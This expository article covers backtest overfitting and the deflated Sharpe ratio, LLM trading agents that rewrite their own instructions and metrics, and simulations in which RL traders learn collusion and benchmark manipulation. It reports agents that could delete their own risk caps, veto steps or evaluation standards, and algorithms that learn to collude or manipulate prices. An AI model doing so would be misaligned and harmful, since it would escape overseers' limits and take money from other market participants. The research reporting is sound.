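The more strategies a program tries on the same past prices, the more its best result is due to luck, a problem called backtest overfitting. If 1,000 strategies with no forecasting ability, each with a true Sharpe ratio of zero, are backtested on one year of daily prices, the best of them can look profitable by chance.

A year is too short to measure a Sharpe ratio precisely. With about 252 trading days, the error in a daily ratio has a standard deviation of roughly 1/√252. Analysts annualize the daily ratio by multiplying it by √252, so the error in the annual ratio has a standard deviation of about 1. The 1,000 results will therefore form a bell curve around zero with that standard deviation.

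A worthless strategy has about a 0.07% chance of a Sharpe ratio above 3.2. If 1,000 such strategies are independent, the chance that all of them stay below 3.2 is 0.9993^1000, or about 50%. So in about half of such searches, the best strategy will have a Sharpe ratio above 3.2, which would look exceptional to anyone who did not know about the other 999.

Bailey and López de Prado (2021), in *Finance Is Not Excused*, give a formula for the average score of the best of N independent trials:

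(1 − γ)Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γΦ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))

Here γ is a constant of about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. The formula gives about 1.6 for ten trials, 2.5 for a hundred, and 3.26 for 1,000, which is close to the 3.2 above. Longer records lower these values because the error shrinks with the square root of time. With ten years of data, the best of 1,000 would average about 1.0.

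Each of Allen and Karjalainen's runs could score up to 25,500 rules, so their results would have been almost worthless as evidence if they had not used separate years for selection and testing.

Investment products show a similar pattern. Bailey and López de Prado cite a 2015 study of exchange-traded funds (ETFs) launched in the United States from 1993 to 2014. Their strategies beat the market by about 5% a year in backtests before launch, but roughly matched it afterwards. Selecting strategies for their backtest results would produce this drop, although some of the strategies may have worked until other investors copied them.

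### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Some investment professionals halve the Sharpe ratio from a backtest, a habit that Bailey and López de Prado say has no scientific basis. The right deduction depends on how many strategies people tried. Harvey and Liu (2013) proposed one way to calculate it, and *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) proposed another, which also allows for returns that do not follow a bell curve.

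Their method first sets a threshold, SR₀, by multiplying the formula above by the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across all the trials. This estimates what the luckiest worthless strategy would have scored. The deflated Sharpe ratio is then:

DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀)√(T − 1) / √(1 − s·SR + (k − 1)SR²/4)]

SR is the observed ratio per period, T is the number of returns, s measures how lopsided the returns are, k measures how often extreme returns occur, and Φ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. If the strategy with an annual ratio of 3.2 was the only one tried, and its returns follow a bell curve, the threshold is zero and the DSR is 0.999. If it was the best of 1,000, the threshold rises to 3.26 and the DSR falls to about 0.48, far below the usual cut-off of 0.95. A DSR of 0.99 would mean that a lucky search is an unlikely explanation for the past result, if the method's assumptions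 hold, not that the strategy has a 99% chance of future profit.

One assumption is that the trials are independent. Evolved rules share pieces with their parents, and near-copies give nearly the same result. Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, found that 100 trials by a language-model search amounted to only six to eight independent ones. Counting all 100 as independent sets the threshold too high, so a good strategy could fall below it.

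The method also requires complete records. *VST (2026)*, which describes software agents that search for trading signals, selected the best 20 of 852 candidate portfolios. All 20 scored above the chance threshold, as did only 27 of the other 832. But the developers could not calculate the full correction because they had stored summary scores, not the underlying returns.

The deflated test also requires clean data. Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, planted a strategy that used future prices, which no real trader could have. The strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 35 and passed the test completely, because the test corrects only for luck. Finally, the formula treats past returns as draws from one stable distribution. A strategy with a legitimately high score could still fail the next year because the market had changed, which is why people want adaptive programs.

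### Each rewrite is another trial

A developer who tests some rules, picks one and locks it can at least count the trials, but the count keeps growing if the program keeps rewriting itself. Chang and Lyu's program creates 200 new networks a week, or about 10,400 a year. Most never make a forecast that anyone acts on, so a log of the versions that traded would leave them out. The log would also leave out earlier runs that the staff abandoned, perhaps after changing the fitness score. Some trials happened before the developer started. Allen and Karjalainen acknowledged that their building blocks resembled rules others had already studied, and they tried to limit the danger by using only simple ones that had been around for decades.

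In Gençay's 2026 experiments, a language model proposed up to 100 strategies in a search, and the software recorded every backtest. The searches covered 453 US stocks and 39 ETFs. None of the model's strategies passed the evaluation, which corrected for multiple testing and used later data, although simply holding the market did pass. In the follow-up, Gençay built the correction into the search itself. Of the 37 searches with the correction, 36 reported no strategy that could be certified, while all 16 searches without it reported a strategy. The correction did not lead to better strategies, as performance on later data was statistically indistinguishable from zero in both groups. Building the correction into the search also creates a weakness, because a search can sometimes lower the threshold for certification by adding mediocre candidates.

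These are preprints by one independent researcher testing his own system. Strict tests will also reject many modest strategies that work. For example, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 would need about 11 years of data before its average result reached the usual 95% standard, even with no other trials to correct for.

A fairer way to test a program that keeps changing is to have it make each forecast before the price arrives, then judge the whole sequence of forecasts, whichever versions produced them. Chang and Lyu did this, and fixed a configuration before scoring the evaluation years. The test can still overstate performance if developers try many such programs and report the best. It also measures the program's way of changing itself rather than the version now in use. A network that took over on Monday has five days of results by Friday, and an annualized Sharpe ratio estimated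 from five days has a standard error of about 7, so someone asked to approve that network would have almost no record to go on.

### What firms use in live trading

Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl write in *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective* that the most sophisticated firms already make "substantial use" of machine learning in trading, for example to read financial reports, gauge the mood on social media, generate trading signals and carry out orders. They describe firms as researching autonomous trading agents, but do not name a firm that trades with rules a program has evolved by itself. The Dutch regulator found that trading firms regularly updated the weights in their forecasting models. This evidence is firmer because it came from the firms, but it concerns parameters, not new rules.

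Published research is a poor guide to what firms do. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 studies of language-model systems that produced trades and tested them, mostly research systems. Only 47 reported explicit trading costs, and only 50 clearly used test data from a later period than the training data. Researchers also have little reason to publish a profitable rule, since other traders would copy it. Published evolved rules may therefore look worse than the best private ones.

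Bailey and López de Prado argue that some firms must be able to extract a profit, and note that mathematicians and scientists founded a disproportionate share of the best-performing funds. But picking the best of many funds after the fact is the kind of selection they warn about, and it doesn't show what software those funds run. A fund's good returns could come from an evolving program, from the people who overrule it, or from luck. To check a firm's claim, an outsider would need dated forecasts made before the prices were known, a record of which version of the program made each one, and a count of the programs the firm had tried and dropped. Firms have commercial reasons to keep all of these private.

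## Trading agents that rewrite their own instructions

Genetic programming changes a rule at random and keeps the changes that score well. A language model can instead read a record of its trades, look for what went wrong and write itself a new instruction in plain English. The new instruction is easier to read than a randomly altered rule, but it may be no better justified, because a model can write a convincing explanation for a loss that was only bad luck.

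A trading agent of this kind begins the day with written instructions, a list of its current holdings and some tools. The instructions might be to fetch six months of prices, calculate each share's volatility and search for news. The agent calls a tool and reads the result before choosing its next step. It then proposes an allocation, say 10% in Nvidia and 5% in cash, which ordinary software turns into orders. After prices move, the software calculates the profit or loss.

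### What the agent can change

Xia and colleagues define self-evolution as changes that the agent manages itself and keeps for later decisions. The general surveys of AI agents define it in much the same way. Xia and colleagues' survey now covers studies up to 30 September 2026.

The simplest thing for a trading agent to change is its memory. FinMem, a trading agent from 2023, sorts its observations into layers that fade at different speeds. Other agents condense past trades into short lessons. Xia and colleagues warn that such a summary can contain details that never appeared in the original log. An agent that wrongly recorded that a company's shares always fall after its earnings report could keep trading on that mistake.

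An agent can also rewrite its instructions, its workflow (the order of steps and the division of work between several agents), or the code that turns data into trades. A workflow change could remove the step at which a risk-checking agent may veto an order. Xia and colleagues call changes to code, workflow or the update procedure "structural self-evolution". In practice, the line between these changes and changes to instructions is blurry, because written instructions can contain a formula or prescribe a sequence of steps.

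The survey describes these mechanisms as still experimental in trading, not standard industry practice. It recommends that developers report what can change, what triggers an update and which past period the update draws on, and that they keep logs and a way to restore earlier versions. Assumptions about trading costs and order execution should stay fixed, since otherwise results might improve only because the simulated trades became cheaper. Developers should also test the updated agent on data they have set aside.

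### One cycle of EvolveTrade

EvolveTrade, the agent that Kim and colleagues built, makes one decision a day, at the market close. Its original instructions require it to use three tools, which fetch prices, run Python code and search for news up to the day before. It must calculate at least the 20-day return, volatility and Sharpe ratio of each share. It then gives every share a weight and a line of reasoning. The weights, including cash, must total 100%, and the agent cannot bet on a price falling.

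After every five trading days, the model reviews the stored weights, reasoning and returns. Its task, set by a fixed prompt, is to identify which parts of the instructions contributed most to good or poor performance, then rewrite them. The prompt discourages vague advice such as "be more careful" and calls for edits tied to something the agent did. It sets no objective, so the model can choose how to trade off higher returns against smaller losses.

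The model can rewrite its instructions except for one short block of text. That block lists the permitted assets, the data cutoff dates and the output format, requires the weights to total 100%, and instructs the agent to avoid needless trading. The model can change any other limit on risk.

Kim and colleagues print the best-performing instructions from January 2025, which had grown to three pages. The instructions capped any one share at 15% of the portfolio and the largest three at 40%, and required at least six holdings. Before making certain small trades, the agent had to repeat its calculations in at least three versions. None of these rules were in the original text. The caps were labeled "non-negotiable", but the next revision could have deleted them. In a separate test that September, the agent put 19.5% in JPMorgan Chase, which the January cap would have forbidden. Two copies of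 the agent can therefore start from the same text and end up with different limits.

The revisions also changed how the agent used its tools. With fixed instructions, it calculated the same five measures on at least 90% of days, whether the market was rising or falling. With revised instructions, it ran code 2.6 to 4.5 times a day instead of about once, and during the April 2025 fall it began to estimate how large a severe loss might be.

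By 10 September 2025, one set of revised instructions contained a formula that scored each share on its Sharpe ratio, momentum, volatility and past falls, then converted the scores into weights with a softmax. The model had edited only its instructions, but this comes close to rewriting strategy code. The agent with fixed instructions calculated similar figures that day but set its weights by general judgement, giving JPMorgan 6%. The next day the revised portfolio gained 1.18% and the fixed one 0.67%. Kim and colleagues picked this day as an illustration, so it shows how a revision can affect a return but not how often revisions help.

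### Results over six months

The main test covered six separate months. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini in the first three and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in the other three. The table compares the agent with a version whose instructions were fixed and with a portfolio that bought equal amounts of the 15 shares and held them. The agents' figures are averages of three runs. Figures in brackets are the maximum drawdown, the largest fall from an earlier peak.

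| Month | EvolveTrade | Fixed instructions | Buy and hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 5.1% (2.4%) | 3.3% (2.8%) | 4.1% (2.1%) |
| April 2025 | −6.6% (9.1%) | −4.7% (9.8%) | −2.5% (10.9%) |
| September 2025 | 6.8% (1.3%) | 4.9% (1.4%) | 5.8% (0.8%) |
| November 2025 | −1.1% (4.5%) | −2.2% (5.2%) | 0.1% (3.7%) |
| February 2026 | 2.9% (2.7%) | 2.3% (2.1%) | 0.2% (1.8%) |
| April 2026 | 3.7% (0.9%) | 4.7% (0.8%) | 9.2% (0.5%) |

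EvolveTrade earned more than the fixed agent in four months and more than buying and holding in three. It returned an average of 1.8% a month, against 1.4% for the fixed agent and 2.8% for buying and holding, which requires no agent. Its drawdown was larger than the buy-and-hold portfolio's in every month except April 2025. Kim and colleagues emphasise the comparison with other language-model agents, where EvolveTrade does better.

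Much of the shortfall comes from April 2026, when EvolveTrade kept an average of 40% in cash while shares rose. A simpler agent with fixed instructions and no tools held 4% in cash and gained 11.6%.

A month is also a very short test of self-revision. The agent trades the first five days under its original instructions, so in a month of 20 trading days only three revisions affect any trade. The annualized Sharpe ratio over 20 days has a standard error of about 3.5. In January, EvolveTrade's ratio was 5.1 and the fixed agent's was 2.9. The two held many of the same shares on the same days, so the difference between their ratios is somewhat more reliable than either ratio, but it is still weak evidence. Repeating each month three times shows how much the model's choices vary, but not how the agent would do in a different market.

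Kim and colleagues also ran a 50-day test from 2 September to 10 November 2025. EvolveTrade gained 10.6% with a maximum drawdown of 3.0%, while the fixed agent gained 8.9% with a drawdown of 4.4%. The result is encouraging, but the period includes September, one of EvolveTrade's best months in the main test.

Trading costs don't explain the difference between the two agents. A charge of 0.1% on the value traded took only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points off EvolveTrade's monthly returns, and EvolveTrade traded less than the fixed agent in all six months. A more serious problem is that the simulation shows the agent the day's closing price and then lets it trade at that price, which a real trader could not do. When Allen and Karjalainen delayed their evolved rules' trades by a day, most of the forecasting advantage disappeared. EvolveTrade relies on patterns lasting weeks or months, so a delay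 may reduce its returns less, but Kim and colleagues did not test this.

### Whether the revisions caused the gain

Since both agents use the same model and tools, the difference between them should come from the revisions or from chance. Kim and colleagues also ran ablations, testing versions of the agent with parts removed or held fixed.

In one test, the agent received prices and news but had no tools. Letting it rewrite its instructions lowered its return in five of the six months. In another, the agent kept its tools but could revise only its trading strategy, such as how to weigh signals and size positions. It beat the fixed agent in three of the six months. The benefit of rewriting instructions therefore seems to depend on having tools that the agent can learn to use better.

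How often the agent revised its instructions also mattered. Over the three GPT-5-mini months, it averaged 0.2% a month with daily revisions, 1.0% with revisions every three days, 1.8% with every five and 1.5% with every seven. The fixed agent averaged 1.2% over the same months, so daily revision was worse than none, probably because the agent was reacting to noise. The main results use the five-day interval, which did best in those same months, so part of EvolveTrade's lead may come from that choice.

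### A system that revises its own yardstick

EvolveTrade's developers chose how to measure its results. *AI Trading's Alpha Singularity* (Li, Liu and Liu, 2026) describes Agora, a system that can also change the metrics it uses to judge its strategies. Li, Liu and Liu argue that a search against a fixed score will eventually exploit whatever the score doesn't penalise. In one comparison, a single language model spent ten rounds improving formulas for picking stocks. Its score on the training data rose steadily, but the portfolio built from its formulas lost money in 2026.

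A system that can change the score could approve any strategy by lowering the standard. Agora therefore divides the work among nine separate copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. One copy writes the formulas and another writes the metrics. No copy can read another's conversation, and software controls what information passes between them.

The system picks stocks from the CSI 1000, an index of smaller Chinese companies. Li and colleagues split the data into training years (2014–19), test years (2020–25) and a final period, January to May 2026, that the software hides from every agent.

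A research agent starts each round by suggesting topics. Before passing the suggestions on, the software removes dates and descriptions of market conditions, which could hint at what happened after 2019. The formula writer then proposes formulas that rank the stocks, and three evaluators write reports on how the formulas performed in the training years. Next, the metric writer proposes a change to the metrics, such as a new scoring function in Python. The software checks that the code runs safely on artificial data.

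The software then scores the formulas on the test years under the new metrics, combines them into a portfolio and backtests each one. Three more evaluators report on the results. At the end of the round, the software saves the formulas that passed, updates its record of how well each metric predicts performance, and summarizes each panel's reports for the next round. The evaluators don't vote, so the summary can include their disagreements. A round takes about 45 calls to the model, and the full run of 100 rounds took about 60 hours.

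Agora started with four metrics. The metric writer proposed about 80 more, and the system accepted two. One, from round 21, sorts stocks into five groups by a formula's score and checks whether returns rise steadily from the lowest group to the highest. The other, from round 50, penalises formulas that fall more than 20% behind the index or trade heavily. Li and colleagues acknowledge that both ideas are standard in the industry. Agora could also have changed its learning methods and the building blocks of its formulas, but it had added nothing to either after 100 rounds.

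The software automatically accepts a metric if its scores have a correlation above 0.3, in either direction, with the formulas' Sharpe ratios in the training years. It needs only three observations, and with so few, a worthless metric would pass about 80% of the time. The round-50 metric had stronger evidence, with a correlation of 0.56 over 26 observations. The round-21 metric was instead accepted after the metric writer requested it and the evaluators agreed. Its correlation was 0.47 at the time and had fallen to 0.16 by round 100 as the formulas changed, but Agora kept using it because the software removes a metric only when its correlation is below 0.05.

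### Strategies kept for their test scores

Li and colleagues write that in each round the software keeps a formula if it passes a backtest on the test years, 2020–25. In an appendix, they write instead that formulas enter the system's shared memory once they pass evaluators given only training data, which leaves some doubt about whether the test years affect selection. If the main description is right, the software uses the test years to choose formulas, so those years no longer provide an independent test.

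Suppose the system tested 1,000 worthless formulas on almost six years of data, and a formula needed a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 to pass. About 110 would pass by luck, with an average ratio of about 0.7 that would vanish on new data.

Li and colleagues base their main result on 2026 data, not on 2020–25. From the 94 formulas that Agora kept, they test the 30 with the best training scores. Filtering formulas on 2020–25 first is legitimate and does not contaminate the 2026 result, but it makes some comparisons less fair. Rival methods such as genetic programming chose their formulas from the training years alone, so Agora may have done better because it had six more years of recent data to select on, not because it revised its metrics.

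The test years also influence the metric writer. Its only information about how formulas performed in those years comes from four possible labels, ranging from "far above" to "far below", but it receives them for 100 rounds. Li and colleagues estimate that at most about 2,000 bits could leak this way, and they expect the real influence to be much weaker.

### Agora's result in 2026

Over 91 trading days, Agora's portfolio gained 10.5% after estimated costs, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.87. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about −2 to 6, so the data are compatible with a strategy that loses money. The result also comes from a single full run. When Li and colleagues reran the strongest competing system, which used reinforcement learning, with a different random seed, its Sharpe ratio fell from 1.33 to −3.06.

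A frozen version of Agora, which could not change its metrics, scored −0.38. This result doesn't isolate the effect of self-revision, because the frozen version also ran for 5 rounds instead of 100 and lacked a reinforcement-learning component. When Li and colleagues used only the ten best formulas from each version, the scores were close, at 3.78 and 3.45. They also gave the frozen version the two accepted metrics from the start, which raised its score to 0.02, and then ran it for 20 rounds, which lowered it to −1.96. They take this to mean that continued revision matters more than the metrics it produced. That may be true, but each figure comes from one run, and changing the random seed can move a score by as much as these changes did.

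In a comparison test, Claude produced 50 formulas in one answer, with no feedback, and these scored 0.66. On 91 days of data, the difference between that and Agora's 1.87 could easily be chance (p = 0.38). The 2026 result therefore doesn't show that 100 rounds of self-revision improved on what the underlying model could do in one answer.

The backtest also seems to handle trading costs incorrectly. When Li and colleagues raised costs to five times the normal rate, Agora's Sharpe ratio rose from 1.87 to 1.92. They explain that costs affect both the shares the portfolio buys and the shares it bets against. But a trader pays costs on both, so higher costs should reduce the profit twice. The backtest probably subtracts costs from the return of the shares it bets against, which makes those shares look worse and the bet look better. At normal costs, the error is probably a few percentage points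 a year, since doubling costs took about two points off the annual return of the shares Agora bought.

Most of the profit came from betting against shares. The shares Agora bought rose at an annual rate of 6.5%, less than the index's 9.8%. A trader normally has to borrow a share to bet against it, and Li and colleagues have not yet checked whether traders could borrow enough shares in these small Chinese companies.

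### Prices the model may remember

A language model's training text can also contain the answers to a backtest. If that text runs to the end of 2024 and researchers test the model on 2023, the text may include reports that Nvidia's shares soared that year. Even without reproducing any actual price, the model could have a slight preference for the right companies, which would be enough to improve its results. Separating the experiment's training and test data by date doesn't solve this, because the model was trained on the later text before the experiment began. Evolved rule trees don't have this problem, as they start from random pieces.

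Kim and colleagues tested EvolveTrade only on months after each model's knowledge cutoff, and their tools withheld later prices and news. This addresses the most direct form of the problem. Any remembered prices would probably also have helped the fixed agent, which used the same model, so they would distort the comparison between the two agents less than the comparison with buying and holding. A 2026 paper by Jeon and Lee, which Kim and colleagues cite, uses another safeguard, hiding the companies' names from the model.

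Agora's software can keep data out of messages, but it can't remove what Claude learned in training, which probably covers much of 2020–25. Li and colleagues report that the final 30 formulas had a positive Sharpe ratio in all six of the earlier half-years they checked. These earlier results add little to the 2026 result because all six half-years fall in the test years. Claude may have learned in training how these companies performed in those years, and Agora may already have selected formulas that did well in them.

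### Separating new strategies from live orders

*Vibe-Trading* (Wu, Li and Huang, 2026) describes a framework in which an agent can write a new strategy without gaining permission to trade on it. When an agent adapts a strategy, the software saves the new version with a link to the old one and marks it as unvalidated, so it cannot inherit the old version's test results. To trade, the agent needs a separate mandate from the user. The mandate limits what the agent may buy, the size of its orders, its borrowing and how long the permission lasts, and good research results do not extend it.

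Wu and colleagues ran 250 software tests of these and other boundaries, and all passed. They have not reported any trading returns. Their only trials with a working language model were four runs of two financial calculations on made-up inputs. The model saved the correct numbers every time, but in one run it then declined to confirm them, and in both option-pricing reports it described a daily figure as annual.

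They leave for later research the question of whether an agent can improve its strategies across many tasks. The mandate limits how much a bad revision can lose, but the software checks only whether each order falls within the mandate, so a strategy made worse by revision could keep losing money without breaking any limit.

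## Manipulation and collusion that trading algorithms can learn

The tests of EvolveTrade and Agora used recorded prices, which stay the same whatever the agent buys. In a real market, a large order moves the price, and other traders respond to it. An algorithm that learns from profit can therefore learn to exploit its effect on prices and rivals, sometimes in ways that would be illegal if people planned them. Manipulation means distorting a price to profit from the distortion. Collusion, roughly, means that competitors compete less so that they all earn more. Researchers have seen algorithms learn both in simulations without anyone programming the strategies.

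### How a rule can emerge from rewards

In reinforcement learning, an algorithm tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually comes to favour the actions that led to higher rewards. One of the simplest versions is Q-learning. The algorithm keeps a table with a row for every state s (a situation it can recognise) and a column for every action x. Each cell, Q(s, x), estimates the total reward from taking that action now and the best-looking actions afterwards. After each action, the algorithm updates one cell:

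Q(s, x) becomes (1 − α)Q(s, x) + α[π + ρ max Q(s′, x′)]

Here π is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′, x′) is the highest estimate in that state's row. The discount factor ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, and α is the learning rate. The algorithm usually picks the action with the highest estimate but sometimes picks one at random, because otherwise it might never try an action whose estimate is too low.

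Suppose two traders both know that an asset is underpriced. If both buy moderately, each earns 18. If both buy heavily, they push the price up further and each earns 16. If just one buys heavily, that trader earns 20 and the other earns 15. In a single round, each trader earns more by buying heavily, whatever the other does.

Now suppose they meet again and again, and each can see only whether the price rose moderately or steeply last time. It rises steeply if either of them buys heavily. With ρ = 0.95, the estimates in each trader's table could settle here:

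| Last price rise | Buy moderately | Buy heavily |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 360 | 324 |
| Steep | 319 | 320 |

The algorithm picks the larger number in each row, so its rule is to buy moderately until the price rises steeply, then buy heavily. When both traders follow this rule, a trader who cheats earns 20 once and 16 from then on, which is worth 324 today, while a steady 18 is worth 360. No programmer wrote the rule. It came from changes to only the four numbers in the table, which has no entry for the other trader.

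The same formula could also lead both traders to buy heavily for ever, depending on what happens while they learn. Learning is also slow. If the top-left estimate were 300 and α were 0.1, another round of moderate buying would raise it to 300.3. Closing half the gap to 360 would take about 140 such rounds.

### From shop prices to securities

The concern began with retail pricing. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and three co-authors let Q-learning algorithms set prices for competing sellers in a simulated market. The algorithms learned, without communicating, to charge more than the competitive price. If one cut its price, the others cut theirs for a while, and then all gradually returned to high prices.

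Those sellers could see each other's past prices. A securities trader normally sees the market price but not who placed each order, and the price also moves for unrelated reasons. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether algorithms would still learn to collude under these conditions.

The simulation by Dou and colleagues extends a market model that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. Each round offers a new asset that expires when the round ends, much like an option on its last day. Informed traders know what the asset will pay. Noise traders buy or sell at random. A third group, called information-insensitive investors, ignores news about the asset and buys more when the price is below its long-run average. This group might include pension funds hedging a risk. A market maker sees the combined orders of the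 informed and noise traders, without knowing who sent what, and sets the price. It tries to avoid both mispricing the asset and being left with a large holding.

The informed traders are Q-learning algorithms, and the main experiments have two of them. Each receives the asset's current value, its previous value and the previous price, then chooses one of 15 order sizes. Values and prices are rounded to a limited number of levels, so each algorithm's Q-table has 46,500 cells. The reward is (v − p)x, where v is the asset's value, p its price and x the amount bought.

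To measure collusion, Dou and colleagues calculate:

Δ = (π_C − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

π_C is the average profit the algorithms actually earn, π_N is what they would earn by competing fully, and π_M is what they would earn as a perfect cartel. A Δ of 0 therefore means competition and a Δ of 1 means a cartel. In the basic model, two competing traders each buy enough to move the price a third of the way from its average to the true value, while each member of a cartel moves it only a quarter of the way. The payoffs of 16 and 18 in the earlier example come from these amounts. Even a perfect cartel would thus earn only 12.5% more than two competitors.

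### Learned punishment

Dou and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times. With little noise trading and many information-insensitive investors, Δ averaged about 0.75, and the algorithms earned about 10% more than they would have by competing. They did this by trading less aggressively on what they knew.

To find out what kept the algorithms colluding, the researchers forced one trained algorithm to place a larger order for a single round. It earned more that round, and the other earned less. In the next round both traded aggressively, which cost them both money. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy, because a price beyond some threshold sets off the punishment.

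In another test, the researchers moved the price with an unexpected order from the noise traders. An order equal to 0.25% of an algorithm's usual order did not change what the algorithms did next. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all set off about equally aggressive trading. The algorithms were responding to the price, so they "punished" each other even when neither had deviated. The reaction was much weaker a round later, whereas in the two-state example it would never end.

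In the most convincing test, the algorithms did not receive the previous price. Without it, they could not learn the punishment, and Δ fell to zero.

The algorithms reached this behaviour in stages. Early on, when most choices were random, aggressive orders earned the most, so both algorithms came to choose them more often. As random choices became rarer, the algorithms more often traded aggressively against each other, and their estimates of the payoff from aggressive orders fell. Eventually, restraint had the higher estimated payoff after a moderate price move. Restraint then produced another moderate move, which led to more restraint and raised the estimated payoff from restraint further. Dou and colleagues describe this as pattern recognition rather than reasoning.

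### Collusion through a shared bias

When noise trading is heavy, the price reveals little about a rival's order, so the algorithms can't sustain collusion by punishing rivals that deviate from it. They still earned more than they would have by competing, because of how Q-learning responds to unlucky results.

Suppose an algorithm's estimate is 320 for an aggressive order and 319 for a restrained one, and α is 0.01, as in the main experiments. The aggressive order normally earns 16, but this time random orders move the price and it loses 200. Its estimate drops to 317.8. The algorithm then switches to the restrained order, so the low estimate stays uncorrected unless it randomly picks the aggressive order again. An equally large stroke of good luck would have raised the estimate to 322.2, but the algorithm would then have kept placing the order, and ordinary results would have brought the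 estimate back down.

Noise causes larger gains and losses on larger orders, so the algorithms are more likely to abandon aggressive trading by mistake. Each then profits from the other's mistake. When the researchers forced one algorithm to deviate in this setting, it gained at the other's expense, and both returned to their earlier behavior in the next round. The same bias dominated when there were few information-insensitive investors, whether noise trading was light or heavy.

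Dou and colleagues call learned punishment "artificial intelligence" and the shared bias "artificial stupidity". Both raise the algorithms' profits at other people's expense. With light noise trading, the two algorithms earned a combined average of about 108, nearly all from the information-insensitive investors. With heavy noise trading they earned about the same, but 20 of that came from the noise traders. In both cases, more collusion left prices further from the asset's true value and made the market less liquid.

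Raising the discount factor, ρ, increased collusion through punishment but had little effect on the bias. A higher ρ strengthens the threat of punishment because later profits count for more in the algorithm's calculations.

### Is it collusion without an agreement?

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion". He argues that it means a secret agreement, and that Dou and colleagues themselves say there was no agreement, communication or intent. They define collusion by behaviour instead. By their definition, traders collude if they earn more than they would by competing and each could gain in the short term by deviating, at the others' expense.

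Brown's objection is stronger against the shared bias, where only the algorithms' own errors hold them back. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that Calvano and co-authors might not count this as collusion either. With learned punishment, the disagreement seems to be mostly about the name, because each algorithm's response serves the same purpose as an agreement in a human cartel. The headlines overstated the experiment's findings. Fortune (2025) wrote of "price-fixing cartels", but the algorithms in this market choose only how much to trade, and the market maker sets the price.

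### Would it happen in a real market?

Each simulation in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* ended only when both algorithms' preferred actions had stayed the same for a million rounds, which took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds. At one round a second during US stock market hours, the shortest simulation would take more than three years and the longest about 8,500. Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop on AI in finance, called its theory solid and its experiments well executed, but doubted that firms could train algorithms for so long.

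Dou and colleagues reply that hedge funds often train such algorithms in simulated markets before using them in live ones, and that a billion rounds are feasible in simulation. This answers the objection about time, but the algorithms in the experiment learned alongside each other, whereas rival funds would normally train theirs separately. An algorithm that had learned to punish a simulated rival might meet a real one that ignored the punishment. The shared bias seems more likely to survive separate training, because it doesn't depend on either algorithm responding to the other.

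Yang also noted that market conditions probably vary widely from one period to the next, and questioned whether there would be enough observations for training. The simulation's basic conditions never change, and no new firm enters while the algorithms are learning. A firm that joined a market where others were holding back could profit by trading aggressively, at least until the others reacted. Dou and colleagues varied the number of algorithms from two to nine. With heavy noise trading, Δ fell as the number grew, and with light noise trading it fell once there were at least four. Large stock markets have many more informed traders than that, so this kind of collusion seems more plausible in a small, specialised market.

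The result otherwise held across a range of learning rates, and when the market maker also used Q-learning. Giving the algorithms a longer memory strengthened collusion through punishment. Yang cites work by the economists Colliard, Foucault and Lovo that found similar caution in market makers using Q-learning, which failed to undercut each other's prices. The paper by Dou and colleagues is still a working paper, which they listed in July 2025 as under revision for the *American Economic Review*.

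None of this shows that trading algorithms have colluded in a real market. Dou and colleagues cite evidence of collusion among human traders, including 1990s research into why Nasdaq dealers avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar. They also note that US regulators have approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning. So the opportunity to collude and the technology both exist, but they describe their simulations as a proof of concept.

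Trading agents built on language models might need far fewer rounds to learn collusion or manipulation, because their training text already describes how cartels and manipulators operate. The tests of EvolveTrade and Agora can't show whether this is true, because neither system had a rival that could respond. A useful test would put several such agents in one simulated market, let their orders move the price, and force one to deviate, as Dou and colleagues did.

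### Learned manipulation

A trader can manipulate a price without colluding with anyone. A familiar method is spoofing, in which a trader places orders it means to cancel so that others misjudge supply or demand. As early as 2015, *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard) analysed market manipulation as a reinforcement-learning problem.

*Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman, 2022) simulated a different kind of manipulation. A financial benchmark is a published figure, often calculated from trades, that determines what other contracts pay. The simulated manipulator had a financial stake in the benchmark and also traded in the market behind it. It could therefore lose money on its trades and still profit overall if they moved the benchmark enough. The paper tested simple strategies that involve no learning and strategies produced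 by deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network instead of a table.

The manipulator did worse in the market but gained much more on the benchmark. The traders' combined market gains fell, but their total gains rose once the manipulator's benchmark gain was included, so a regulator who looked only at that total might conclude that the manipulation was beneficial. Under natural assumptions, the cost falls partly on outsiders who hold the other side of the benchmark contracts and may never have traded in that market. The ordinary traders in the simulation followed simple fixed strategies. Real traders might notice the distortion and trade against it, which would make manipulation more expensive.

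The researchers gave the manipulator an incentive by letting it profit from the benchmark. The experiment therefore shows that an algorithm can learn to manipulate, but not that it would do so under every reward. A firm could create the same incentive by accident. If it rewarded a trading algorithm for the value of everything the firm owned, and the firm owned contracts tied to a benchmark, the algorithm could raise its reward by moving the benchmark.

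Reinforcement learning may not be the best tool for a deliberate manipulator. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, simulated a market for one asset in which profitable manipulation was mathematically possible. They compared a reinforcement-learning algorithm with a conventional method, giving both the same amount of data. The conventional method already had the right equations for how orders move prices and only had to estimate the numbers in them. It did better when prices were calm, but neither method found the manipulation when prices were very volatile.

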